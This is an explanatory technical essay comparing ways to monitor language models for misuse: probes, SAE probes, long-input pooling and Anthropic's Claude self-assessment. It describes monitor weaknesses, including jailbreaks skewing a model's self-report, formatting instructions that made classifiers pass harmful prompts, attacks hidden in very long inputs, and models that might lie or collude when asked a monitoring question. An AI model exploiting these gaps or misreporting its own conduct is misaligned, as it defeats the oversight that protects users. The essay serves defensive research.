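An operator can add a question such as "Did the user ask for anything harmful?" to the end of a conversation and have the monitored model answer it, instead of using a second language model. This gives the operator a large model's judgement for a few dozen extra tokens, which weakens the usual case for probes. In an OpenAI comparison, probes trained on enough labelled examples still beat the model's own answers, and the most dependable probes read the activations that the question produced. The main objection to asking the model is that if a user has tricked it into helping, it may also misjudge what it has done.

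### Why an added question is cheap

When a language model processes a token, each layer computes a query, a key and a value from the token's activations. All three are lists of numbers. The layer compares the token's query q with the keys k₁, k₂, … of all the tokens so far and uses the results to take a weighted average of their values v₁, v₂, …:

output = Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d) vᵢ / Σᵢ exp(q·kᵢ/√d)

Here d is the number of entries in a key. This step brings information from earlier tokens into later ones, and attention pooling in probes has the same form.

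A token's keys and values depend only on that token and the ones before it, so later text doesn't change them. Programs that serve language models keep these keys and values in memory, in a key-value cache (KV cache), so the model doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for every new word. With the cache, an added question also takes little computation. If a 40-token question follows a 2,000-token conversation, the model processes only the 40 new tokens, while a separate monitor would have to process all 2,000 plus its own instructions. The model still compares each new token with all the stored keys, so the question takes somewhat more computation after a long conversation than after a short one.

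This saving disappears if the question comes before the text. Every token of the conversation then draws on the question, so the stored keys and values no longer apply. The difference is largest when an operator monitors for many categories of harm, each with its own question, as Tillman and Mossing (2025) explain in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. Let N be the number of categories, C the cost of processing the conversation and c the cost of processing one question. The extra cost is roughly

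question before the text: N × (C + c)

question after the text: C + N × c

With ten categories, a 2,000-token conversation and 40-token questions, the model has to process 20,400 extra tokens in the first case and 2,400 in the second. Of those 2,400 tokens, 2,000 are the conversation itself, which the model has to process again because Tillman and Mossing copy it into a single user message as plain text. If the operator adds the questions to the original conversation instead, the conversation is already cached and the model only has to process the 400 tokens of questions.

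Putting the question before the text could improve accuracy, because the model's processing of the text can then depend on the task. Tillman and Mossing tested a template that mentions the category both before and after the text. For probes, it was only slightly better than putting the question at the end, so they used the end-only template, which takes less compute, for their main probe results.

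### Probes against GPT-4o's own answers

Tillman and Mossing work at OpenAI, and theirs is the GPT-4o study whose results differed from those of McKenzie and colleagues. They used three kinds of data:

- 2,610 passages that experts had labelled by hand for OpenAI's content moderation. The tests covered harassment and violence.
- 10,000 pairs of questions and answers from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4o. The same version of GPT-4o that they probed wrote the answers, and a language model with the answer key marked them right or wrong.
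- About 10,000 film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, half positive and half negative.

The simplest monitor was GPT-4o's own zero-shot answer, meaning its answer with no examples in the prompt. Tillman and Mossing asked for "Yes" or "No" and computed an AUROC from the difference between the model's scores for the two words. They compared this with a plain linear probe on the last token of the text and with prompted probing, in which a linear probe reads the last token after the question is added. All the probes used activations from about three-quarters of the way through the model's layers, where they worked best.

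They also trained a probe on features from a sparse autoencoder, which describes each token with about 64 active features out of roughly 512,000. The probe takes each feature's highest value in the text, keeps the 1,000 features whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples, and applies logistic regression to those.

With few labelled examples, prompted probing was generally the best kind of probe and outperformed the plain probe by the most. With many examples, the SAE probe matched it. GPT-4o's zero-shot answers were a strong baseline, but all three kinds of probe could beat them with enough training data.

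However, a handful of labels may not be enough to justify a probe. Tillman and Mossing also tested linear artificial tomography, which finds the main direction in which activations differ between pairs of examples without using their labels. With little data, it did about as well as prompted probing, but it never beat GPT-4o's zero-shot answers.

Putting labelled examples in GPT-4o's prompt didn't help either. The researchers tried 1 to 32 examples, and on the moderation tasks, more examples tended to make the answers worse. The passages were often hundreds of tokens long, so the prompts may have become too long for the model to use well. At least in this setup, training a probe was a better way to use the labels.

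The probes' clearest win was on factual errors, where all of them did much better than asking GPT-4o whether it had been right. But the researchers sampled five answers to each question and kept only the questions that GPT-4o got right every time or wrong every time. The label therefore depends on the question alone, so a probe could do well by recognising hard questions without checking the answer. That would still help an operator decide which answers to distrust, but it is weaker evidence that the activations reveal a particular mistake.

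### Why the question helps a probe

Tillman and Mossing think the question makes the model gather the relevant information into its last token, where a linear probe can use it. Without the question, that information may be spread over many earlier tokens. Taking the highest value of each SAE feature across those tokens would then gather it in a similar way, without running the model again. This could explain why combining the two methods brought no substantial gain.

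The film reviews fit this explanation. The SAE probe did badly on them when it had little training data, and it improved when the researchers used only the last token's features. If the last token of a review contains most of the information about whether the reviewer liked the film, the other tokens mainly add noise.

Asking a question could also bring out knowledge that the model has but its activations don't otherwise show. Tillman and Mossing doubt that this mattered much here, because SAE probes did about as well without a question when labels were plentiful. They also combined the prompted probe's score with GPT-4o's yes-or-no score. The combination did no better than the better of the two alone, so an operator with a good prompted probe gains little by adding the model's answer.

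### Changing the language or the format

For the moderation tasks, Tillman and Mossing also tested the probes on text unlike their training data. In one test, they trained the probes on English passages and tested them on other languages. In the other, either the training data or the test data was single messages, and the other was conversations with several turns. They ran each test on two categories of harm, for four cases in total.

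Probes that differ in accuracy on familiar data are hard to compare on unfamiliar data, so the researchers compared them at equal accuracy on familiar data. Prompted probing matched or beat the plain probe on the unfamiliar text in all four cases, while the SAE probe did worse than the plain probe in two. The SAE probe did worst when the language changed. The methods differed less when the format changed.

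These results favour prompted probing for an operator whose labelled examples are mostly in one language, but the evidence is limited. The harassment test set had only 149 positive examples before the researchers split it. At an AUROC of 0.9, the standard error would be nearly 0.02 even on the full set of 522 passages, so small gaps between methods could be due to chance.

The comparison also leaves out two strong baselines. Tillman and Mossing didn't fine-tune a language model on the same labels, though they mention informally that a much smaller moderation model, fine-tuned on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on the moderation tasks. They also put little work into their zero-shot prompts and didn't let GPT-4o reason before it answered, so they expect their figures for its answers to be too low.

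### Claude's reports on its own conversations

Anthropic has used a trained version of the same idea since June 2026. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies. Claude then writes a brief report on whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, the kind of harm, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused, with a one-sentence explanation. The user doesn't see the report, and it doesn't become part of the conversation.

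Claude was trained to write these reports, whereas GPT-4o in the OpenAI study only answered a question. AI寒武纪's *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026), a Chinese article about the system, describes two stages of training. In the first, a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, applied the full safety rules to conversations and wrote example reports for Claude to imitate. Only the report counted towards the training penalty, so Claude didn't learn to imitate the harmful conversation before it. In the second, Claude earned rewards for correct formatting, the right verdict, category and subcategory, stating correctly whether it had refused, and a priority score close to the stronger model's.

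At a false positive rate of 1% on Claude Fable 5, self-assessment catches 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags as potentially harmful. For high-priority conversations the figure is 94%. Both figures measure agreement with another classifier, which can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 conversations are harmful and the stronger classifier flags 800 of them and nothing else. Self-assessment would catch 624 of the 800. It might catch all or none of the other 200, so its actual true positive rate could be anywhere from 62% to 82%. Any of those 200 that it caught would be counted as false positives. Self-assessment could also miss the same kinds of harm as the stronger classifier, and the 78% would not reflect those misses.

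Some evidence for the value of self-assessment doesn't depend on the other classifier. Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. AI寒武纪 describes a single API customer with more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. In September, self-assessment also led Anthropic to a group using Claude Code to automate romance and investment scams. These findings are a good reason to add self-assessment to an existing system, but they don't show how much misuse still goes undetected.

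How well the method works depends heavily on the model's size. In a test of four model sizes, also at a false positive rate of 1%, the smallest model caught about 16% of violations and the largest caught 96%.

With a large model, self-assessment also worked well on kinds of misuse that were missing from its training. When Anthropic removed all examples of either cyberattacks or financial fraud from the training data, detection of the missing kind hardly fell, and for fraud it stayed at 80% to 90% or more. This is useful to an operator who can't list every kind of misuse in advance, and it suggests that Claude was using general knowledge of harm as well as the categories in its training.

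An FPR of 1% would still produce far too many alarms for people to review one by one. Anthropic instead groups the flags by organisation every night and sends accounts with several high-risk flags in a day to its safety team. If a harmless customer has 50 conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false flag, the chance of three or more flags is about 1.4%. A customer with 50 harmful conversations would almost certainly get at least three.

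Real errors aren't independent. For example, a security tester's legitimate work can look suspicious all day. For such customers, an administrator can add a list of permitted targets to the instruction, so that Claude flags only attacks on other targets.

### Can a model judge what it has just done?

A jailbreak that gets a model to help may also affect its report on the conversation. In *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, O’Shei (2026) argues that small moderation models are not capable enough to interpret some conversations but are isolated from whatever got the main model to comply. Self-assessment uses the same weights for the review, so it works only if the added instruction overcomes the attacker's influence.

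*Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found a related problem in experiments. Language models rated actions as safer and more correct when they believed the actions were their own than when identical actions came without that attribution. The effect was strongest for actions the model had just generated. This condition always holds when Claude assesses itself, because it reviews a reply it has just written.

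The template used by Tillman and Mossing may reduce this bias, because it presents the conversation as a passage for the model to evaluate. But the operator then loses the saving from the cache. The template also might not remove the bias, since *Self-Attribution Bias* suggests that models partly recognise their own answers regardless of how the prompt attributes them.

A model that complies with a harmful request can still report it accurately. 新智元's *难怪Claude突然封号！Anthropic自曝：你聊的每句话，它都在后台悄悄举报* (2026) describes an example that Anthropic published. A user claims to be running a company security exercise and asks for a script that encrypts a folder, then asks Claude to make it delete the original files, leave a ransom note and spread to other computers. Claude writes the code, then reports the conversation as ransomware, states that it didn't refuse, and gives it the highest priority, 10. Anthropic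 chose this example, so it shows only that such a report is possible. The detection rate on conversations in which a jailbreak worked would be more useful, because misuse that Claude refuses is easier to report and less urgent to catch.

A separate model also reads the attacker's persuasive text, but it has different weights and didn't write the reply, so a trick that works on one model may fail on the other. Zhang and colleagues answer the objection mainly by using self-assessment as one layer among several, so another classifier may still catch a conversation that Claude misjudges. This helps only to the extent that the layers make different mistakes, and other monitors trained on labels from the same stronger model may make the same ones.

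The objection is harder to answer when the danger comes from the monitored model itself. A model that deceives its user could also lie in its report, as AI寒武纪 notes. Tillman and Mossing warn that a monitoring question could signal a model to cover up unsafe behaviour, which would affect prompted probes as well as written answers. A plain probe avoids this risk because it adds nothing to the model's input. Tillman and Mossing take their results on factual errors as a sign that such collusion isn't yet a problem, but they say nobody has shown that these methods work when training gives a model a strong incentive to collude.

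### What remains of the cost argument

Self-assessment reuses the monitored model's computation, just as a probe does. AI寒武纪 reports that self-assessment adds less than 2% to the computation on Anthropic's real traffic, while some separate classifiers need almost a quarter as much computation as the system they monitor. A probe may add even less computation than self-assessment, but switching to one would save at most that 2%.

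The share depends on the length of the replies. According to the same article, an assessment takes about ten output tokens. That would leave little room for an explanation, so harmless conversations presumably get a shorter report. Ten tokens add 2% to the output for a 500-token reply and 50% for a 20-token reply. With prompted probing, the model still has to process the question, but it doesn't have to write anything because the probe reads the activations at the question's last token.

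For an operator that runs its own large model, low cost is therefore a weak reason to choose a probe over asking the model, and speed is a better one. Self-assessment starts only when the reply is complete, while a probe that scores every token can stop a harmful reply partway through. When Anthropic tested self-assessment as a way to block attacks in real time, it reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers could see which messages were blocked and rephrase them until one got through. Anthropic therefore runs it in the background, so attackers don't learn that Claude has flagged them.

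## Do sparse autoencoders make better detectors than plain probes?

Developers can also try to improve a probe by having it read the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead of the raw activations. Many of these features correspond to recognisable concepts. Most evidence suggests that this doesn't make probes more accurate. The broadest comparison found no overall gain from SAE probes, and several reported wins were against weak baselines. The main exception is a detector of personal data that the Japanese company Rakuten uses in production. SAEs have been more successful at helping developers find flaws in their training data, although simpler tools can often find the same flaws.

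### How an SAE rewrites activations

An SAE's encoder turns an activation h into a much longer list z of feature values, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder then approximates h as b + Dz, where b is a constant vector and each column of the matrix D is one feature's direction, a vector with as many entries as h.

Training an SAE takes a lot of text but no labels. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, give a common form of the training objective, which is to minimise the average of

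loss = ‖h − (b + Dz)‖² + λ Ω(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises descriptions that use many features, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Ω(z) is often the sum of the absolute feature values.

Suppose h = (3, 4), b is zero, and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The decoder can rebuild h exactly from z = (3, 4, 0) or from z = (0, 0, 5). The feature values add up to 7 in the first case and 5 in the second, so with λ = 0.1 the losses are 0.7 and 0.5. Training therefore favours the second z, which has only one active feature. Researchers hope that directions found this way correspond to single concepts.

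The SAE that Tillman and Mossing trained for GPT-4o enforces sparsity directly, by keeping only the largest values for each token. Training it took 136 billion tokens of text, though an operator could reuse it for many different probes. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet.

### From features to a probe

Most of these features have nothing to do with any one monitoring task, so a developer usually selects a few. The method that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, applied computes a difference for each feature i:

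Δᵢ = | average of zᵢ over positive examples − average of zᵢ over negative examples |

It keeps the k features with the largest differences and fits a logistic regression to them. Here is an example with two harmful texts, A and B, and two harmless ones, C and D:

| Feature | A | B | C | D | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Question marks | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
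| Cooking | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Chemistry | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With k = 2, the developer keeps "weapons" and "question marks". A classifier that subtracts the second value from the first scores the texts 3, 5, −2 and −4, which separates them perfectly. But question marks have nothing to do with harm, and this classifier would fail on a harmful question. The developer can notice this problem by reading the names of the chosen features, whereas it is much harder to see in a plain probe's thousands of weights.

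Kantamneni and colleagues expected SAE probes to do well when labels are few, unbalanced or partly wrong, because a classifier with a few meaningful inputs is less likely to fit chance patterns in the training data. But SAE probes could also do worse than plain probes. The encoder computes the features from the activations, so the features can't contain more information about the text than the activations do, and they usually contain less because the reconstruction is imperfect.

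### A test on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page, whether one sentence implies another, and whether a place in New York is in Manhattan. Most have little to do with safety. The probes read the last token's activations at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs. The researchers repeated their core tests on Llama-3.1-8B.

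They compared the SAE probes with five methods that read raw activations:

- logistic regression, the ordinary linear probe
- logistic regression on the main directions in which the activations vary
- nearest neighbours, which looks up the labels of the most similar training examples
- XGBoost, which combines many decision trees
- a small neural network

The researchers imitated a practitioner who tries every available method, picks the one with the highest AUROC on validation data, and only then runs it on the test data. They selected on validation data because trying many SAE probes and reporting whichever did best on the test data would have favoured SAEs. They ran this procedure once with the five baselines alone and once with SAE probes added. If SAE probes are useful, adding them should raise the test score.

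With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, the practitioner picked an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and having that option slightly lowered the average test score. An extra option can lower the score because a method may score best on the validation data by luck and then do worse on the test data.

SAE probes did no better in the harder conditions. The researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples, and in another test they varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. The practitioner picked SAE probes on up to 40 datasets, but the average score didn't meaningfully improve at any setting. The researchers also flipped up to half of the training labels. This made the validation data unreliable too, so they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, and the SAE probe had no advantage.

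SAE probes also lost to logistic regression under distribution shift. For eight tasks, the researchers trained both on ordinary examples and tested them on altered ones, such as text in another language or with cartoon characters in place of historical figures. In the task of detecting the phrase "living room", a single SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it responded to the English words and not at all to the French translation. Its name, "mentions of living rooms", was sensible but didn't indicate this limit.

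The researchers tried to improve the SAE probes by having OpenAI's o1 rank the features by relevance and dropping the low-ranked ones. This raised the AUROC by 0.024 and 0.052 on two tasks, far less than the probes had lost through the shift, so irrelevant features accounted for only a small part of the loss.

### Does pooling explain the earlier wins?

Earlier probes that used features from the whole text gave more favourable results. In October 2024, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, reported preliminary experiments at Anthropic on detecting prompts related to biological weapons. They took each feature's maximum value over all tokens and trained a classifier on synthetic prompts. It matched or slightly beat a probe on raw activations on most of the synthetic test sets, but did slightly worse on a set called "human". It was most clearly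 ahead on prompts in other languages and encodings, where its AUROC was 0.96 and the raw-activation probe's was 0.90.

In *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a broader advantage for sparse autoencoders. They summed each feature's values over all tokens, then set the result to 1 if the sum exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise. Classifiers on these binary values detected jailbreaks, harmful prompts and toxic text with an F1 above 0.8, and they beat both a word-based classifier and a probe on raw activations. However, that probe used only the last token, and last-token probes did badly in McKenzie and colleagues' tests, so it was a weak baseline.

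Taking the maximum over tokens works much better for SAE features than for raw activations. A feature is zero unless something activates it, so its maximum shows whether a concept appeared anywhere in the text. The individual numbers in a raw activation usually don't correspond to concepts in this way. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, −2) and (−2, 3), and a probe with weights (1, 1) gives each a score of 1. Taking the maximum in each dimension produces (3, 3), which resembles neither token's activation and scores 6. According to Kantamneni and colleagues, Bricken and colleagues pooled their raw activations this way, which would have weakened the baseline.

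To measure the effect, Kantamneni and colleagues pooled their SAE features too and then gave the plain probes a suitable pooling method, attention:

| SAE probe reads | Plain probe reads | Datasets on which the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Maximum over all tokens | Last token | 19.6% |
| Either, chosen on validation data | Last token or attention pooling, chosen on validation data | 8.7% |

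More than half of the wins disappeared once the plain probe could also read the whole text. But the numbers are small. The percentages would fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, although the paper mentions 60.

Pooling therefore explains much of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that both Gallifant and colleagues and Kantamneni and colleagues examined pooling, so the use of pooling alone can't explain their different conclusions. The two studies also differed in their data and how they selected features. Settling the question would require running both methods on the same model and data, with the same classifier and an attention probe as the baseline.

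The same doubt applies to the GPT-4o study, in which Tillman and Mossing's SAE probes beat plain probes that read the last token. Taking the maximum or the average of the raw activations made the plain probes worse. Tillman and Mossing did not test attention pooling, so part of the SAE's advantage may again have come from access to the whole text. With plenty of labels, a probe on just 10 features was competitive at detecting harassment, which supports the idea that a few features can capture a concept.

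### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*. They tested SAEs on detecting harmful intent in prompts that differ from the training data, a task they chose because they expected SAEs to do well on it. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B with about 4,000 prompts, some with jailbreaks added. They then tested the probes on 3,850 unfamiliar prompts, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to repeat a dangerous prompt in capital letters.

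A plain linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC above 0.999 even on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe on a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, an SAE probe did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers predicted. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Pooling didn't help much here, perhaps because the activations at the end of the user's message already contained the relevant information.

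Part of the gap came from information that the SAE had discarded. A linear probe trained on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations scored only about 0.002 lower than one trained on the original activations when tested on familiar prompts, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones. An operator who checked the SAE only on familiar data would hardly notice the loss.

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, objected that such tests provide little evidence about SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce better classifiers, because nobody has shown that classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that the size of the gap still suggests a failure to find the right concepts, either because harmful intent isn't a single concept in the model or because the SAEs are poor. Under either explanation,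 the plain probe is the better monitor for this task.

DeepMind's team gave SAE research a lower priority after this and other disappointing results. In December, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) described a broader move from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to using methods that researchers can test on concrete safety tasks.

### A detector in production

The best evidence for SAE probes comes from Rakuten, which uses them to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes the system. The probes run on Llama 3.1 8B, a separate model that processes the messages alongside the main one. For privacy reasons, the developers trained the probes entirely on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones in English and Japanese.

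On the real messages, the SAE probe found a larger share of the personal details than plain probes did. It also beat attention probes, which the developers had tuned extensively, so weak pooling doesn't explain the result. The task may suit SAEs because the detector has to label each token instead of the whole text, and because Llama 3.1 8B doesn't officially support Japanese. On synthetic English-only data, the SAE probe had no advantage over the plain one.

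Goodfire also suggests that its SAE generalised better because it was smaller than most, relative to the model. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that an SAE's size made little difference to how well their probes worked, so the language and the type of task seem more likely explanations.

The SAE probe still didn't beat a simple baseline. The developers fine-tuned DeBERTa, a much smaller language model, on the same task. It matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each personal detail and did better when a partial match was enough. In the probe's favor, Goodfire argues that an operator can later add other detectors to the same model at almost no extra cost, without retraining the existing ones.

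*The First Mechanistic Interpretability Frontier Lab* (2026), a Latent Space podcast episode with two Goodfire staff, covers why SAE features sometimes do worse than raw activations at detecting hallucinations, harmful intent and personal data. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in a favourable result, but its staff don't present SAEs as better in general.

### Newer SAEs and missing labels

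Better SAEs might change the result, but progress has been slow. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs published between October 2023 and December 2024 and found a slight improvement over time that wasn't statistically significant. *Shaped SAEs* (Delafrooz Noroozi, Puranik and Madhow, 2026) introduced a design that transforms the activations before looking for features. The design beat older SAEs and raw activations on SAEBench, a standard set of tests, but its gains on Kantamneni and colleagues' datasets were marginal. Its wins also came under a tight limit on how many features a classifier could use, which ordinary probes don't have.

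*SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests SAEs and linear probes on artificial activations whose features are known exactly. Probes trained with labels detected these features with an average F1 of 0.974, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. In a real model, an SAE might miss a concept because the concept isn't a separate feature. These results show that SAEs can miss part of a concept even when it is a single feature.

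SAEs may be more useful when an operator has no harmful examples. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) looks for prompts that differ from known safe ones. Switching from raw activations to SAE features raised the average AUROC of one such detector from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least 8 billion parameters. *NExT-Guard* (2026) uses SAE features to monitor text as the model writes it, without training on labelled tokens. A prompted monitor doesn't need labelled examples either, so it is the right baseline for these methods.

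If even a few harmful examples are available, a simpler remedy is to add many harmless ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained several kinds of probe on 1 to 10 positive examples of spam or dishonesty. Using hundreds or thousands of negative examples, rather than only as many negatives as positives, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average. The benefit didn't clearly carry over from spam emails to spam text messages.

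SAE probes did have one advantage in that study. When GPT-4o mini wrote additional spam emails, SAE probes kept improving even with 10 or 20 times the original number of examples. Linear probes levelled off, and another simple kind of probe got much worse. An operator who relies heavily on synthetic examples, as Rakuten did, might therefore try an SAE probe.

### Finding flaws in the data

*Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (2025) argues that SAEs are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting known ones. For a monitor, the most useful discovery is often a shortcut in the training data. Smith and colleagues found one among the SAE features that best separated their harmful and harmless prompts. One of these features responded to question marks, because the harmless dataset contained questions while the harmful prompts were all instructions. They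 removed such differences before comparing the probes, which probably helped the plain probe too.

Bricken and colleagues also showed that a shortcut could let harmful prompts past a monitor. Their SAE-based classifier treated instructions about academic formatting, such as a word count or a request for italics, as a sign that a prompt was harmless. They added each of three such instructions separately to 300 harmful prompts, and the classifier passed almost all of the resulting 900 prompts as harmless. The same instructions fooled the probe on raw activations, so the SAE had helped the researchers find a flaw in both monitors. When they looked for weaknesses using the raw activations alone, they found phrases like "Thanks so much for your help!", which had far less effect.

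Simpler methods can find some of these flaws. In a dataset of human and AI writing, Kantamneni and colleagues noticed that a useful SAE feature responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human ones with a space. They then ran an ordinary linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of other text, and it also responded most strongly to punctuation. Counting words or characters would also reveal many such shortcuts, but not more abstract ones such as academic style.

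SAE features can also expose wrong labels. In CoLA, a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one feature often disagreed with the labels and was often right. A majority vote of three language models suggested that about 25% of the labels were wrong. An ordinary probe pointed to many of the same errors, but the feature was much more accurate on the mislabelled sentences than the probe, which had learned from the wrong labels.

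A developer still has to check what each feature responds to, because language models usually write the descriptions and can get them wrong. One feature in the study by Kantamneni and colleagues identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

Checking data this way doesn't require an SAE for the monitored model. Smith and colleagues note that the flaws are in the training texts, so a developer can run those texts through a different model that already has a public SAE, such as Gemma 2. The developer can then fix the data and deploy a plain probe.

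## What happens when the input is very long?

The simplest probes fail on long inputs because a short harmful passage barely changes an average over a million tokens. Better rules for pooling across tokens mostly solve this. In Google's tests on inputs of around 900,000 tokens, a probe that averages over ten tokens at a time missed about 3% of attacks, while prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 6% and the cheaper Flash-Lite missed 55%. Flash had a slightly lower error than the probe when other kinds of input were included, but the uncertainty is too wide to say which of the two is better overall.

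### Why length breaks the simple rules

Suppose an attacker hides a 100-token request in a million tokens of program code. The probe gives each harmful token a score of +10 and each of the other 999,900 tokens a score of −1. The mean is

(100 × 10 − 999,900 × 1) / 1,000,000 = −0.9989

so a probe with a threshold of zero misses the attack. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a harmless input of this kind would average −1, and ordinary differences between documents are much larger than 0.0011.

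Attention pooling catches the request only if the harmful tokens get far more weight than the harmless ones. Suppose each harmful token gets w times the weight of a harmless token. The pooled score is then positive only if 100 × w × 10 exceeds 999,900, so w has to be about 1,000. If the same request appears in a 1,000-token input, w only has to exceed 0.9, so a plain average, where w is 1, would catch it. Training on short texts therefore does little to push a probe toward such extreme weights.

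The maximum is 10 however long the input is, so it catches the attack. But every harmless token is another chance of a false alarm. If each has an independent chance p of a spike above the threshold, the share of harmless n-token inputs that the probe flags is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each harmless token has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a spike, and spikes are independent, the probe flags 0.1% of harmless 1,000-token inputs and 63% of harmless million-token inputs. Flagging only 1% of the million-token inputs would require a chance of about one in 100 million per token. Real spikes aren't independent, because an odd phrase that recurs throughout one codebase can cause many spikes in the same input. The same number of spikes would then affect fewer inputs.

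### Three pooling rules for long inputs

Cunningham and colleagues used an exponential moving average, which they compute from the token scores sₜ one after another:

E₀ = 0

Eₜ = α sₜ + (1 − α) Eₜ₋₁

final score = maxₜ Eₜ

They set α to 0.5, so each new token's score gets half the weight in the average, and the weight of older scores halves at every step. A single high score moves the average only halfway to that score, while several in a row move it nearly all the way.

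Kramár and colleagues introduced MultiMax, which has several "heads", each with its own weight vector vₕ:

final score = Σₕ maxₜ (vₕ·yₜ)

Here yₜ is the token's activation after it passes through a small neural network. Each head picks its own highest-scoring token, so one head could respond to the name of a target and another to a request for malware. In some versions, the researchers train the probe with attention pooling and switch to the maximum only when they run the trained probe. *Speculative Probing*, a 2026 paper on low-compute monitors, compares its own method with MultiMax.

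Their third rule takes an attention-weighted average within a sliding window of w tokens, then the maximum over all windows:

rₜ = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ), for j from t − w + 1 to t

final score = maxₜ rₜ

The window is ten tokens wide, and the probe usually has ten heads. A harmful request only has to stand out among ten tokens, however long the input is. The probe needs little memory because it needs to store only the scores for the current window and the highest result so far. McKenzie and colleagues had earlier used a version with equal weights.

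The table applies these ideas to the attack above and to a harmless million-token input in which one token has a false spike of +10. It leaves out MultiMax, which is the same as the maximum when there is only one head.

| Pooling rule | Hidden attack | Harmless input with one spike |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.999 | −1.000 |
| Maximum | 10 | 10 |
| Moving average, α = 0.5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| Rolling mean of 10 tokens, equal weights | 10 | 0.1 |

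With a threshold of 5, both the moving average and the rolling mean flag the attack but not the spike. Attention weights can undo some of this protection. If the spike gets 20 times the weight of each of its neighbours, the rolling mean rises to (20 × 10 − 9) / 29 = 6.6, and the probe flags the harmless input.

### Google's test with inputs near a million tokens

Kramár and colleagues wanted to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the inputs to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained their probes on only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless texts and 41 attacks that developed over several turns. They trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting values and kept the version with the lowest error on validation data.

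The long harmless inputs combine coding requests from ordinary traffic with public code repositories on related subjects, and average more than 900,000 tokens. In the long attacks, a harmful request comes before the code, after it, or just before the last repository. Attacks whose request also appeared in the training data were left out.

The researchers combine the error rates eᵢ from all their test sets into one figure:

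overall error = Σᵢ wᵢ eᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

The weight w is 5 for the share of attacks a monitor misses, 2 for false alarms on harmless questions about cybersecurity, and 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic. One extra percentage point of false alarms on a set of ordinary traffic therefore costs as much as ten extra points of missed attacks on one of the attack sets. The overall error also covers short attacks and jailbreaks. These are the main results, in order of overall error:

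| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 19.67% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 13.42% | 0.2% | 20.85% | 13.11% | 2.21% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long texts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 4.92% | 2.38% |
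| Rolling attention probe, switched to MultiMax | 1.73% | 1.85% | 22.01% | 11.48% | 2.50% |
| Probe found by automated search | 4.76% | 1.72% | 32.05% | 6.56% | 2.53% |
| Rolling attention probe (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 11.48% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.28% | 3.53% |
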